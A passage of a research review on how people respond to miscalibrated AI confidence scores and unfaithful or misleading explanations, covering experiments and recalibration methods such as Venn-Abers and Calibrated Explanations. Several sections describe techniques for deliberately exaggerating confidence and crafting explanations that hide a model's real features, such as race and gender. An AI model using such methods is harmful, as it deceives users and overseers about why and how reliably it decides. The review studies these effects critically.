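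People found reversed confidence much harder. In that group, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each other group. The "miscalibrated" puzzles of Fregosi and colleagues also had reversed confidence, which suggests that their result overstates the harm from ordinary overconfidence, at least for people who get feedback.

However, few moderators or doctors get an immediate verdict on every case. The separation was also unrealistically good, since an ideal observer could have judged the system correctly 97% of the time.

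### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that overconfident AI advice can help people. Participants answered 32 questions, each with two possible answers, about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments or a person's income. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw advice on the same slider, and could then revise their response. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074).

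The researchers first trained two small neural networks on this data to predict whether people would change their response and by how much. They then used these predictions to choose α and β in

new confidence = σ(α × |logit| + β),

where the confidence is that of the recommended answer. The recommendation never changes, and β sets a minimum confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.80 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.96.

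New participants in the United States saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence, with 50 people for each task. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The gain was statistically significant when the results from both countries were combined.

The conditions favoured exaggerated confidence, because anything that made people follow the advice more was likely to help. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, against 64% to 73% for people alone, and in the original data people left their response unchanged about half the time. If errors were independent, the advice on paintings would be right in about 84% of disagreements. In the 2024 city experiment by Li and colleagues, the system was right in only 56% of the cases where either it or the person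 was right and the other wrong. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the two results.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or give feedback on individual answers, and they note that people may adapt over time. The results of *Learning to Trust* suggest that people would adapt if they received feedback, and the exaggeration would then stop working. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggeration could increase both kinds of bias when decisions are difficult or the stakes are high. Li and colleagues warn that a developer could use the same technique to push users into choices that harm them.

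### People's own confidence

Even perfectly calibrated scores can be hard to use, depending on how they relate to what a person already believes. Suppose one post has a higher score than another and also looks worse to the moderator, but is less likely to be harassment. A moderator who is more willing to remove a post when its score and their own suspicion are higher will then get one of the two wrong. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that calibrated scores can prevent any rational user who decides this way from making the best decisions.

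Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Players guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile after seeing some of the pile and a perfectly calibrated probability from a simulated system. The researchers chose which cards players saw to control how closely players' impressions matched the system's probabilities. When players' first guess was the worse one, those in the two well-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. Adjusting the probabilities to suit players' own confidence gained only about 2 points.

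In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), reported in *As Confidence Aligns*, people's self-confidence also moved towards the system's confidence and could stay there after the system was gone. Feedback weakened the effect. An overconfident system could therefore leave a moderator overconfident about posts the system never scored.

People sometimes resist AI judgments made with high confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) examines how people respond to AI verdicts on whether someone was lying. When the system's accuracy was low, participants' ratings differed from its verdict by an average of 39.5 points for very confident accusations and 22.6 points for very confident findings of truthfulness. Part of each gap arises because a more extreme verdict is further from a cautious person's rating, but that doesn't explain why participants resisted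 accusations more.

### Professionals and real classifiers

Recent studies of professionals give only indirect evidence about miscalibration. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians assessed breast ultrasound images with a real classifier that was 81% accurate. Compared with advice without a score, scores below 90% reduced trust and agreement and made clinicians take longer. Scores of 90% or more were associated with slightly lower diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers attribute to overreliance.

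That last result is doubtful. Accuracy reportedly fell by 0.015 for high scores (p = 0.020) and by 0.087 for low scores (p = 0.675). The second estimate would need a standard error about 30 times as large as the first estimate's, so there may be a mistake in the table. The clinicians also saw all the advice without scores before they saw any with scores, and the classifier, not the researchers, determined which images had high scores. The study did not measure calibration.

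In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a real model gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 every time it was wrong. Its support still made the 11 radiologists more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. A badly overconfident model can therefore be useful to experts, although the result doesn't show whether a calibrated one would have been more useful.

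Professionals may also follow wrong advice for reasons unrelated to its confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system.

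## Experiments on people shown misleading explanations

A moderator who sees two highlighted insults beside a score of 0.95 can check that the post contains the insults, but not that they produced the score. To test how people respond to misleading explanations, researchers have changed quite different things, and their results are easy to confuse. The table applies four of these changes to the flagged post.

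| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanation | The account name drove the score, but the screen highlights the insults. |
| Faithful explanation of a bad model | The account name drove the score, and the screen highlights it. |
| False argument | A fluent paragraph argues that a harmless post is harassment. |
| Tone or length | The same reason appears with "clearly" added, or in twice as many words. |

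A moderator who thinks about the post may notice that an argument is false, and one who sees the account name highlighted may stop trusting the classifier. Neither thinking about the post nor checking the highlights helps a moderator detect an unfaithful explanation, because nothing on the screen contradicts it.

### Explanations that hide the features a model uses

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should use. The students most often wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and left out jail terms and missed court dates. Its predictions were correct for 83% of defendants in held-out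 data.

They also wrote three explanations of this model, each a short list of if-then rules that reproduced at least 97% of its decisions. Forty-one of the original students each saw either one of these explanations or the model's actual rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
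|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is one person and the difference between 70% and 88% is about two people. The difference between the explanations that included race and gender and those that didn't is too large to attribute to chance. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently did little to keep them from being misled.

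An explanation can match a model's decisions without using the same features if the features are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The model returns 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation returns 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. They agree in every case, yet the explanation uses a feature that the model does not. The same problem arises with Potyka and colleagues' credit classifier, which a simple model can imitate using income alone. Changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed would reveal the difference, but the students had no way to do that.

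The students who approved the model were not careless, given what they saw. Six other students could explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much. The explanations were also designed to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary explanation methods hide a feature by accident.

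### Lay and expert readers

Expertise may protect people from unfaithful explanations, but experts may also be quick to accept an explanation that matches what they know. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested this on 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants saw an image and a heat map of the regions that had supposedly driven a model's decision, then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The heat map highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one.

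Participants also saw the explanation's F-score, which measures faithfulness as the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation predicts roughly the same output as the model. The researchers made up the heat maps and set the F-scores close to either 0 or 1. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays, while the students were the experts on telling male butterflies from female ones, because only they had learned how. The table gives the X-ray results in points on the rating scale.

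| Comparison | Effect on doctors | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant rather than irrelevant region, high F-score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Relevant rather than irrelevant region, low F-score | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| High rather than low F-score, relevant region | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High rather than low F-score, irrelevant region | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Doctors had good reason to react to the highlighted region when the F-score was high, since a faithful map that highlights irrelevant tissue suggests a bad model. When the F-score was near 0 (second row), the map gave almost no information about the model, so the region shouldn't have mattered, but it still moved the doctors' ratings by 1.11 points. Being told that the map was nearly worthless reduced its effect by only about two fifths.

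Han and colleagues conclude that experts rely on whether an explanation agrees with their knowledge, while laypeople rely on its faithfulness. The evidence for experts is consistent across the tasks, but the evidence for laypeople is weak. Only one of the four comparisons of high and low F-scores was statistically significant, and the students hardly responded to anything in the X-ray task. People also would not normally see an F-score outside an experiment.

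### Clinicians and biased models

Even a faithful explanation may not help a reader who can't tell that it exposes a fault. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible diagnoses were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians in 13 US states saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone, and each reviewed nine cases.

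A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. Systematically biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the biased models' explanations showed the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

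Han and colleagues' doctors, by contrast, rated a model much lower when its heat map highlighted the wrong region. The difference may come from the tasks. Those doctors were judging the model, using maps designed to be unmistakable, while Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were diagnosing a patient and could easily have mistaken a highlighted bone for noise. The law students also easily recognised a bad model when its rules explicitly mentioned race.

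Good clinical evidence is scarce. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were correct 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The last gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice may have contributed to both gains. A heat map may therefore add little to a useful prediction, but the study provides no evidence about heat maps shown with bad predictions.

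### Reasons invented for a random system

An explanation of a random prediction can't be faithful, because there were no reasons for the prediction. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would notice when a system explained random predictions. Each of the 162 participants classified eight hard-to-check items, saw the system's prediction for each and could then change their answer. The predictions were random and wrong half the time. One group also saw explanations that an algorithm had built to justify whatever the system predicted.

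People who saw explanations switched to the system's answer more often, were more confident in their final answers, and reported more trust. All three differences were statistically significant.

A similar experiment did not find that effect on behaviour. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. Participants judged ten songs, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

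Seven of the 40 people with explanations ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with ten of the 40 without. The difference is not statistically significant, so it does not show that people resisted the bogus explanations. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 25 percentage points in the share who ever switched to a rise of about 10. On average, both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also been right more often before seeing any advice (70% against 63%), which gave them less reason to switch.

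Median self-reported trust, however, was higher with explanations (−0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2) than without (−0.55), although only 31 people completed that questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. None remarked that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about. An organisation that measured only trust could therefore conclude that its explanations were working when they had no detectable effect on decisions.

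Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that mixed results in this field depend partly on how easily people can check the system's output. People can ignore the explanation when checking is easy, but when it is hard they fall back on other cues, such as a reason that sounds right. This sensibly explains why a good presentation can make up for a poor decision, but it doesn't explain the Eurovision result, since participants couldn't check those predictions either. The small sample and people's attachment to their own musical judgement are more likely causes.

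### False arguments

The explanations in the next two experiments were arguments about the question itself, so participants could in principle have found the flaws in them. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 589 people. Participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback labelled as coming from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. Both the verdict and the reason could be wrong.

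A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and a false argument added another 0.32. For true headlines, the reported coefficients are −1.72 for the verdict and −0.72 for the argument. Because the regression included interaction terms, these two figures may measure the difference from false headlines instead of the total effect, in which case the totals would be −1.01 and −0.40. On either reading, the wrong verdict misled people more than the false argument did, but the argument added to the effect.

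Participants gave less credence to logically invalid explanations, in which the stated reason wouldn't support the verdict even if it were true. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by false arguments. Trust in AI made people more susceptible to a wrong verdict, but not to the argument given for it. This suggests that the argument's content persuaded people, and not just its source.

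Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. This comparison was not preregistered, and it probably exaggerates how persuasive deception is. If someone already rates a false headline 2, an honest explanation can lower the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by three.

A misleading explanation can also turn people away from correct advice. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, and six of those came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the advice correctly picked the odd word out, but the explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

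Students were significantly less accurate when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a sound one, but their confidence did not differ significantly. Cabitza and colleagues call the lower accuracy a halo effect, in which a poor explanation makes good advice seem worse. They also infer from the unchanged confidence that students didn't notice the explanations were misleading. If so, it is unclear why the students would reject the advice. The students may have followed the faulty reasoning to a different answer.

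The puzzles with misleading explanations were also different from the puzzles with sound ones, so they may simply have been harder. The finding that misleading explanations hurt weaker students more is partly circular, because the researchers identified weaker students by their accuracy in the same experiment. They describe the study as exploratory.

### Tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the tone of an explanation and the quality of its reasoning independently. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short text, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour described was morally acceptable, and a step-by-step rationale, but no numerical score. Some rationales were sound, while others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers gave each rationale a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such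 as "might" and "clearly".

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Rationale | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |
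| Hedged tone | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral tone | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident tone | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but had no significant effect on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that it suppresses scrutiny. But the reporting rates for tone seem to include responses to sound rationales, because they average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of rationale and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. People could have become less willing to report errors in general without becoming worse at finding them, although Park and colleagues say the effect was strongest for missing steps.

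Participants who missed an error in a flawed rationale trusted the system about as much as those who read a sound one (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who reported the error gave an average rating of 1.99. Finding the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already distrusted the system, or disagreed with its verdict, may have looked harder for errors.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to spot and, in an automated check of six models' own rationales, the most common. Of the three flaws, they are also the most similar to an unfaithful rationale's omission of the real reason for a decision, although that omission may not leave a visible gap in the argument.

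### Length and wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations.

UC Irvine (2025) describes two gaps studied by researchers at the university. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

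This is encouraging because it means a written reason can convey useful information about uncertainty. But Gani and colleagues' results showed that wording about uncertainty is no more reliable than the confidence behind it.

Park and colleagues found that tone had no significant effect on trust, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that wording affected confidence. These findings are compatible if people rely on wording mainly when they have no opinion. Most people have some opinion on whether behaviour is acceptable, but they may have none about the answer to a factual question.

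### Explanations adapted to the user's trust

The same explanation will not suit everyone if people who trust a system too much accept its bad advice and people who trust it too little reject its good advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested explanations that changed with the user's trust. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, saw the AI's answer and confidence, learned the correct answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

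All the decisions and trust ratings came from real participants, usually 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition. In every experiment except the last, the AI was simulated, and chance determined whether its answer was right. The language model GPT-4o then wrote an argument for that answer, which could persuade or inform participants but couldn't faithfully explain how the answer was chosen.

Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Showing supporting explanations only when trust was below 5 reduced rejection of right advice at those times by 13% to 31%. When trust was above 8, the researchers showed counter-explanations, which gave reasons why the AI might be wrong, and this reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Showing supporting explanations all the time worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy.

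The final experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its own rationales. When participants' trust was very low or very high, their accuracy was 67.8% with adapted explanations and 58.4% without any.

The explanations could influence who reached low or high trust, so the people compared at each level may have differed in other ways. Part of the benefit may also come from slowing people down, since a ten-second pause without an explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A deployed system would also need to estimate the user's trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer well from the record of people's decisions. Their best method had a correlation of 0.51 with reported trust.

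### Explanations that cite evidence

Explanations may be more useful if they point to something the reader can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each team answered on its own, then saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%.

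Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The agents' confidence scores were much less useful, and when people and AI disagreed, using them to pick an answer did little better than chance. In one case, an agent backed the team's answer with 95% confidence and another gave a different answer with 80%. The players correctly switched to the second agent's answer because its explanation cited the question itself.

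Ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question and how coherently it reasoned were good predictors of whether the answer was right, but the players' choices were more closely related to surface features, such as quotations and words shared with the question. Citing evidence was the only leading feature that predicted both correctness and the players' choices.

Players chose which answers to adopt, and explanations weren't randomly assigned, so the citations may not have caused the 12%. Agents that cited clues may also have given better answers or faced easier questions. An agent can also choose an answer for one reason and then quote a matching clue, so a citation doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. Citations are still useful because the reader can check whether the clue supports the answer.

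### Faithfulness and calibration in the same experiment

None of these experiments varied faithfulness and calibration separately. Han and colleagues varied the stated faithfulness but kept the stated accuracy at 97%. Lakkaraju and Bastani varied which features people saw, for a model that gave decisions without scores. The experiments on miscalibrated confidence mostly gave people advice without an explanation.

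Srinivasan and Thomason came closest to testing faithfulness and miscalibration together. For the science questions, they tested explanations with both a calibrated AI and an overconfident one, which was right on average about 80% of the time when it showed 95% confidence. Supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI. But that AI was also less accurate overall (64% against 71%), and the two AIs' explanations did not differ in faithfulness. The comparison therefore shows that the value of an explanation may depend on the confidence score shown with it, but it does not test the effect of faithfulness.

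Experiments that test unfaithful explanations and miscalibrated scores separately can't show how people respond to both at once. Suppose people accept 20% of wrong advice when the explanation is faithful and the score is calibrated, 30% when only the explanation is unfaithful, and 35% when only the score is too high. If the effects add up, people will accept 45% when both faults are present. The figure could be nearer 35% if a high score already persuades everyone who can be persuaded, or well above 45% if the explanation and the score each make the other seem justified. Measuring the combined effect requires a fourth group that sees both faults.

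Such experiments are hard to design because, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, readers can't judge an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it. Researchers therefore tend to change something visible along with faithfulness. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, for example, the researchers kept the AI's dose advice but shuffled the contributions listed for each feature. They had experts make sure that none of the shuffled items matched a plausible clinical situation. The explanations were therefore implausible as well as unfaithful, so we can't tell which of the two doctors were reacting to.

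A better test would use unfaithful explanations that are as plausible as the faithful ones, and a task that faithful explanations make easier. Participants could predict how the classifier will score an edited post, then see its actual score. Over many rounds, only faithful explanations should improve their predictions. Running the test with both calibrated and overconfident scores would show whether people can learn to discount unfaithful explanations and overconfidence at the same time. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct for overconfidence within 50 rounds, but their participants saw no explanations and received feedback after every round.

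## Checking and reporting the score and the explanation together

ReCalX recalibrates the scores that an explanation method uses, but the resulting explanation still gives only one number per feature, with no interval. Calibrated Explanations, a method for tabular data, adds an interval to the score and to each feature's weight. In *Calibrated Explanations*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) argue that explaining a badly calibrated model faithfully is more likely to do harm than good, so their method recalibrates first and explains only the recalibrated score.

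### Venn-Abers intervals

The recalibration step is Venn-Abers prediction, which needs a calibration set of labelled cases left out of training. Suppose a lender wants the probability that a new applicant will default:

1. Run the classifier on the applicant and on every calibration case, and record the raw scores.
2. Add the applicant to the calibration set as someone who repaid (label 0). Fit a step function from raw scores to the share of defaults, with the condition that it never falls as the score rises. Its value at the applicant's score is p₀.
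3. Fit the function again with the applicant as a defaulter (label 1). Its value at the same score is p₁.
4. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁. If the lender needs a single number, use p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

With p₀ = 0.60 and p₁ = 0.75, the single number is 0.75/(1 − 0.60 + 0.75) = 0.75/1.15, or about 0.652. This is slightly below the midpoint of 0.675 because the formula balances the errors for the two possible outcomes by making their ratios equal. If the applicant defaults, the better forecast would have been 0.75, which is 1.15 times 0.652. If the applicant repays, the better forecast would have been 0.60, which gives a 0.40 chance of repayment. That is also 1.15 times the 0.348 chance implied by the single number.

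The width of the interval depends mainly on how many calibration cases have similar scores. If both fits group the applicant with the same 19 cases, of which 12 defaulted, p₀ is 12/20 = 0.60 and p₁ is 13/20 = 0.65. With only four such cases, of which three defaulted, the interval runs from 3/5 = 0.60 to 4/5 = 0.80. Löfström and colleagues want users to be able to tell from the interval when the model has had few similar cases. But cases with similar scores may have quite different features, so a very unusual applicant with a common score can get a narrow interval.

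Venn-Abers prediction has a mathematical guarantee if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from one population. According to *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022), the guarantee covers only calibration. Of the two numbers, the one fitted with the true label is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. The guarantee does not cover the single number 0.65.

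Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, write that the interval must contain the true probability, which is too strong if it means this applicant's chance of default. Some applicants with the same raw score may have a 30% chance and others a 90% chance, and the interval describes them only as a group. The interval also doesn't account for errors in the labels or changes in the economy after the lender collected the calibration set. A wide interval can be misleading too. RC Trust's *when calibration makes uncertainty look larger* (2026) describes work by Meltem Aksoy on prediction intervals, where part of the width can come from calibration data that combine unlike cases.

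### Weights with intervals

To explain the 0.65, the method alters one feature of the application at a time. For a category, such as type of housing, it substitutes each of the other values. For a number, it finds a threshold near the applicant's value and substitutes three typical values from the other side. Each altered application goes through the classifier and the Venn-Abers step, and the feature's weight is

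weight = p − average p′,

where p′ is the estimate for an altered application. The ends of the weight's interval are p minus the average upper bound and p minus the average lower bound of the altered applications.

Suppose altering late payments gives an average estimate of 0.45 and an average interval from 0.40 to 0.50. Late payments then have a weight of 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.25. This interval leaves out the uncertainty about the original score, which could be from 0.60 to 0.75. Letting both scores vary gives a range from 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 to 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, which is two and a half times as wide.

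In one of Löfström and colleagues' examples, a patient has a probability of about 0.6 of being diabetic. Glucose has a weight of 0.11 as long as it stays above 106.5. Blood pressure has a small negative weight, but the interval around that weight includes zero, so a doctor can see that blood pressure may not matter. An ordinary attribution would have shown only the weight, without the interval.

The weights are faithful to the recalibrated score by definition, since each one is a measured change in it. But as with leave-one-out attribution, two features that carry the same information can both look minor. And because recalibration uses a step function, a weight can be zero even when the alteration changes the raw score, for example from 0.62 to 0.70, if both values lie on the same step.

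*Calibrated Explanations for Multi-class* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2024) extends the method to more than two classes. *Ensured* (2024) adds tools that show which feature changes would make a prediction less uncertain. For a two-class decision, such a change reduces uncertainty by moving the case to a score that more calibration cases share, so it isn't necessarily useful advice to an applicant.

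### Tests of Calibrated Explanations

Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 two-class data sets. When they explained the same cases 30 times with the same model and calibration set, the weights were almost identical, as expected, because the procedure involves little randomness. They then drew new training and calibration sets 30 times, retraining the model each time. The variance of the most influential feature's weight averaged 0.015 for one type of model and 0.012 for another, compared with 0.016 for the models' own probabilities.

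Löfström and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly robust. But on the diabetes data the variance was 0.015 to 0.017, so the standard deviation was 0.12 to 0.13, larger than the weight of 0.11 that made glucose the main reason in their example. The intervals take the trained model as given, so they don't include this variation, and a narrow interval doesn't show that a reason would remain after retraining. They also didn't check the explanations by removing several features together or by planting a known reason.

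The fast version reduced the average time per explanation on the same data sets from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds. It does this by altering the calibration set once, in advance, instead of altering each new case. For each feature, it scrambles that feature's values in several copies of the calibration set and fits a separate Venn-Abers calibrator to the resulting scores. To explain an applicant's score, it puts the raw score through the ordinary calibrator and through each feature's calibrator, and reports how much each feature's result differs from the ordinary one.

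This saves time, but it gives two applicants with the same raw score the same explanation, because in the published algorithm for classification an applicant's features affect the weights only through that score. Suppose the default rate is 85% among calibration cases with a raw score of 0.9, but 70% among cases that score 0.9 after late payments have been scrambled. Late payments then get a weight of 0.15 for every applicant with a raw score of 0.9, including one who has never paid late. The weights describe how useful a feature is at that score level, so a lender should not give them to an individual as reasons for a decision.

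Neither paper tested whether people make better decisions with these explanations, and both leave the question to future work. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other displays. In *Why not both?* (2025), more than 100 people predicted whether someone's salary exceeded $100,000. Showing the model's probability alone improved their accuracy, mostly when they were unsure and the model was confident. Adding feature explanations didn't improve accuracy further, but it helped people predict the model's behaviour and identify the features it relied on. The experiment showed probabilities without intervals and did not vary calibration.

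Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on loan applications with help from a real classifier. Cau and Spano tried several methods of recalibrating the classifier's scores, but none significantly improved them. High confidence made people follow the classifier more. Shapley explanations did not make people more accurate than the other displays did. Explanations that showed how a different application would have changed the outcome improved accuracy, but people found them harder to understand.

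The classifier's confidence in that experiment was a poor guide to its accuracy. Participants decided on eight applications, and the classifier was right on two of the four with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence. Better calibration might have helped, but Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) studied how calibration affects non-experts' trust and decisions, and found that it was not sufficient alone. They also tested adjusting the scores further, based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities.

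### The choice of recalibration method

Calibrated Explanations depends on Venn-Abers prediction improving the scores, which it usually does. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tried five recalibration methods in a comparison of 21 classifiers. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling, was about as good as Venn-Abers.

| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases improved |
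|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Venn-Abers also had fewer cases of extreme deterioration. Isotonic regression, the step function that Venn-Abers fits twice, slightly increased the average log loss when used alone. This is probably because isotonic regression can return a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which the Venn-Abers formula avoids, and log loss penalizes such extreme predictions very heavily when they are wrong.

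The averages don't show that the strongest classifiers, such as CatBoost, rarely benefited from recalibration and often got worse. Part of the decline may come from training on fewer cases, since the calibration set has to be taken out of the training data. The comparison can't separate this effect from that of recalibration itself. A lender with a strong model should therefore check that the recalibrated scores are better before explaining them. Venn-Abers increased the computing time per prediction by an average of 140%, and Calibrated Explanations repeats that step for every altered case.

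### Explanations that help predict errors

Attributions can also help show whether a decision is wrong. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested this on RoBERTa, a language model. They trained it on one kind of text and applied it to another, where it made many mistakes. For each answer, they computed LIME or SHAP attributions and added them up by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. They then trained a second classifier on 500 labelled examples to predict from these totals whether the answer was right.

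To isolate the effect of the attributions, they trained another version with the same word types but no attributions. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the model was right, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

| Task | Model's top probability | Word types only | Word types and LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a misleading sentence added to the text | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
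| Trivia questions | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Questions that need several steps | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Do these sentences mean the same? | 57.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% |

Attributions helped in every case, but the gain was large only for questions with misleading sentences. Those sentences share many words with the question, so an answer taken from one probably leaves a recognisable pattern in the attributions. Error predictors transferred between trivia and multi-step questions, but not between either of those sets and the questions with misleading sentences.

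The last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so predicting whether the model is wrong amounts to solving the task. Retraining the model itself on the same 500 examples gave about 80% accuracy on both, better than any of the error predictors. But Ye and Durrett were considering users who can only query the model and so can't retrain it.

They call their method calibration, but they measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Good separation doesn't show that the attributions are faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its errors would be very easy to predict, whether or not the highlights were faithful.

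In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) extended the idea by giving the error predictor information about the meaning of the most important words, instead of only their grammatical type, which improved its results. They also trained the original model on extra questions written by larger language models, which made its errors easier to predict. The models whose errors were easiest to predict had attributions concentrated on a few words.

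### A worked audit

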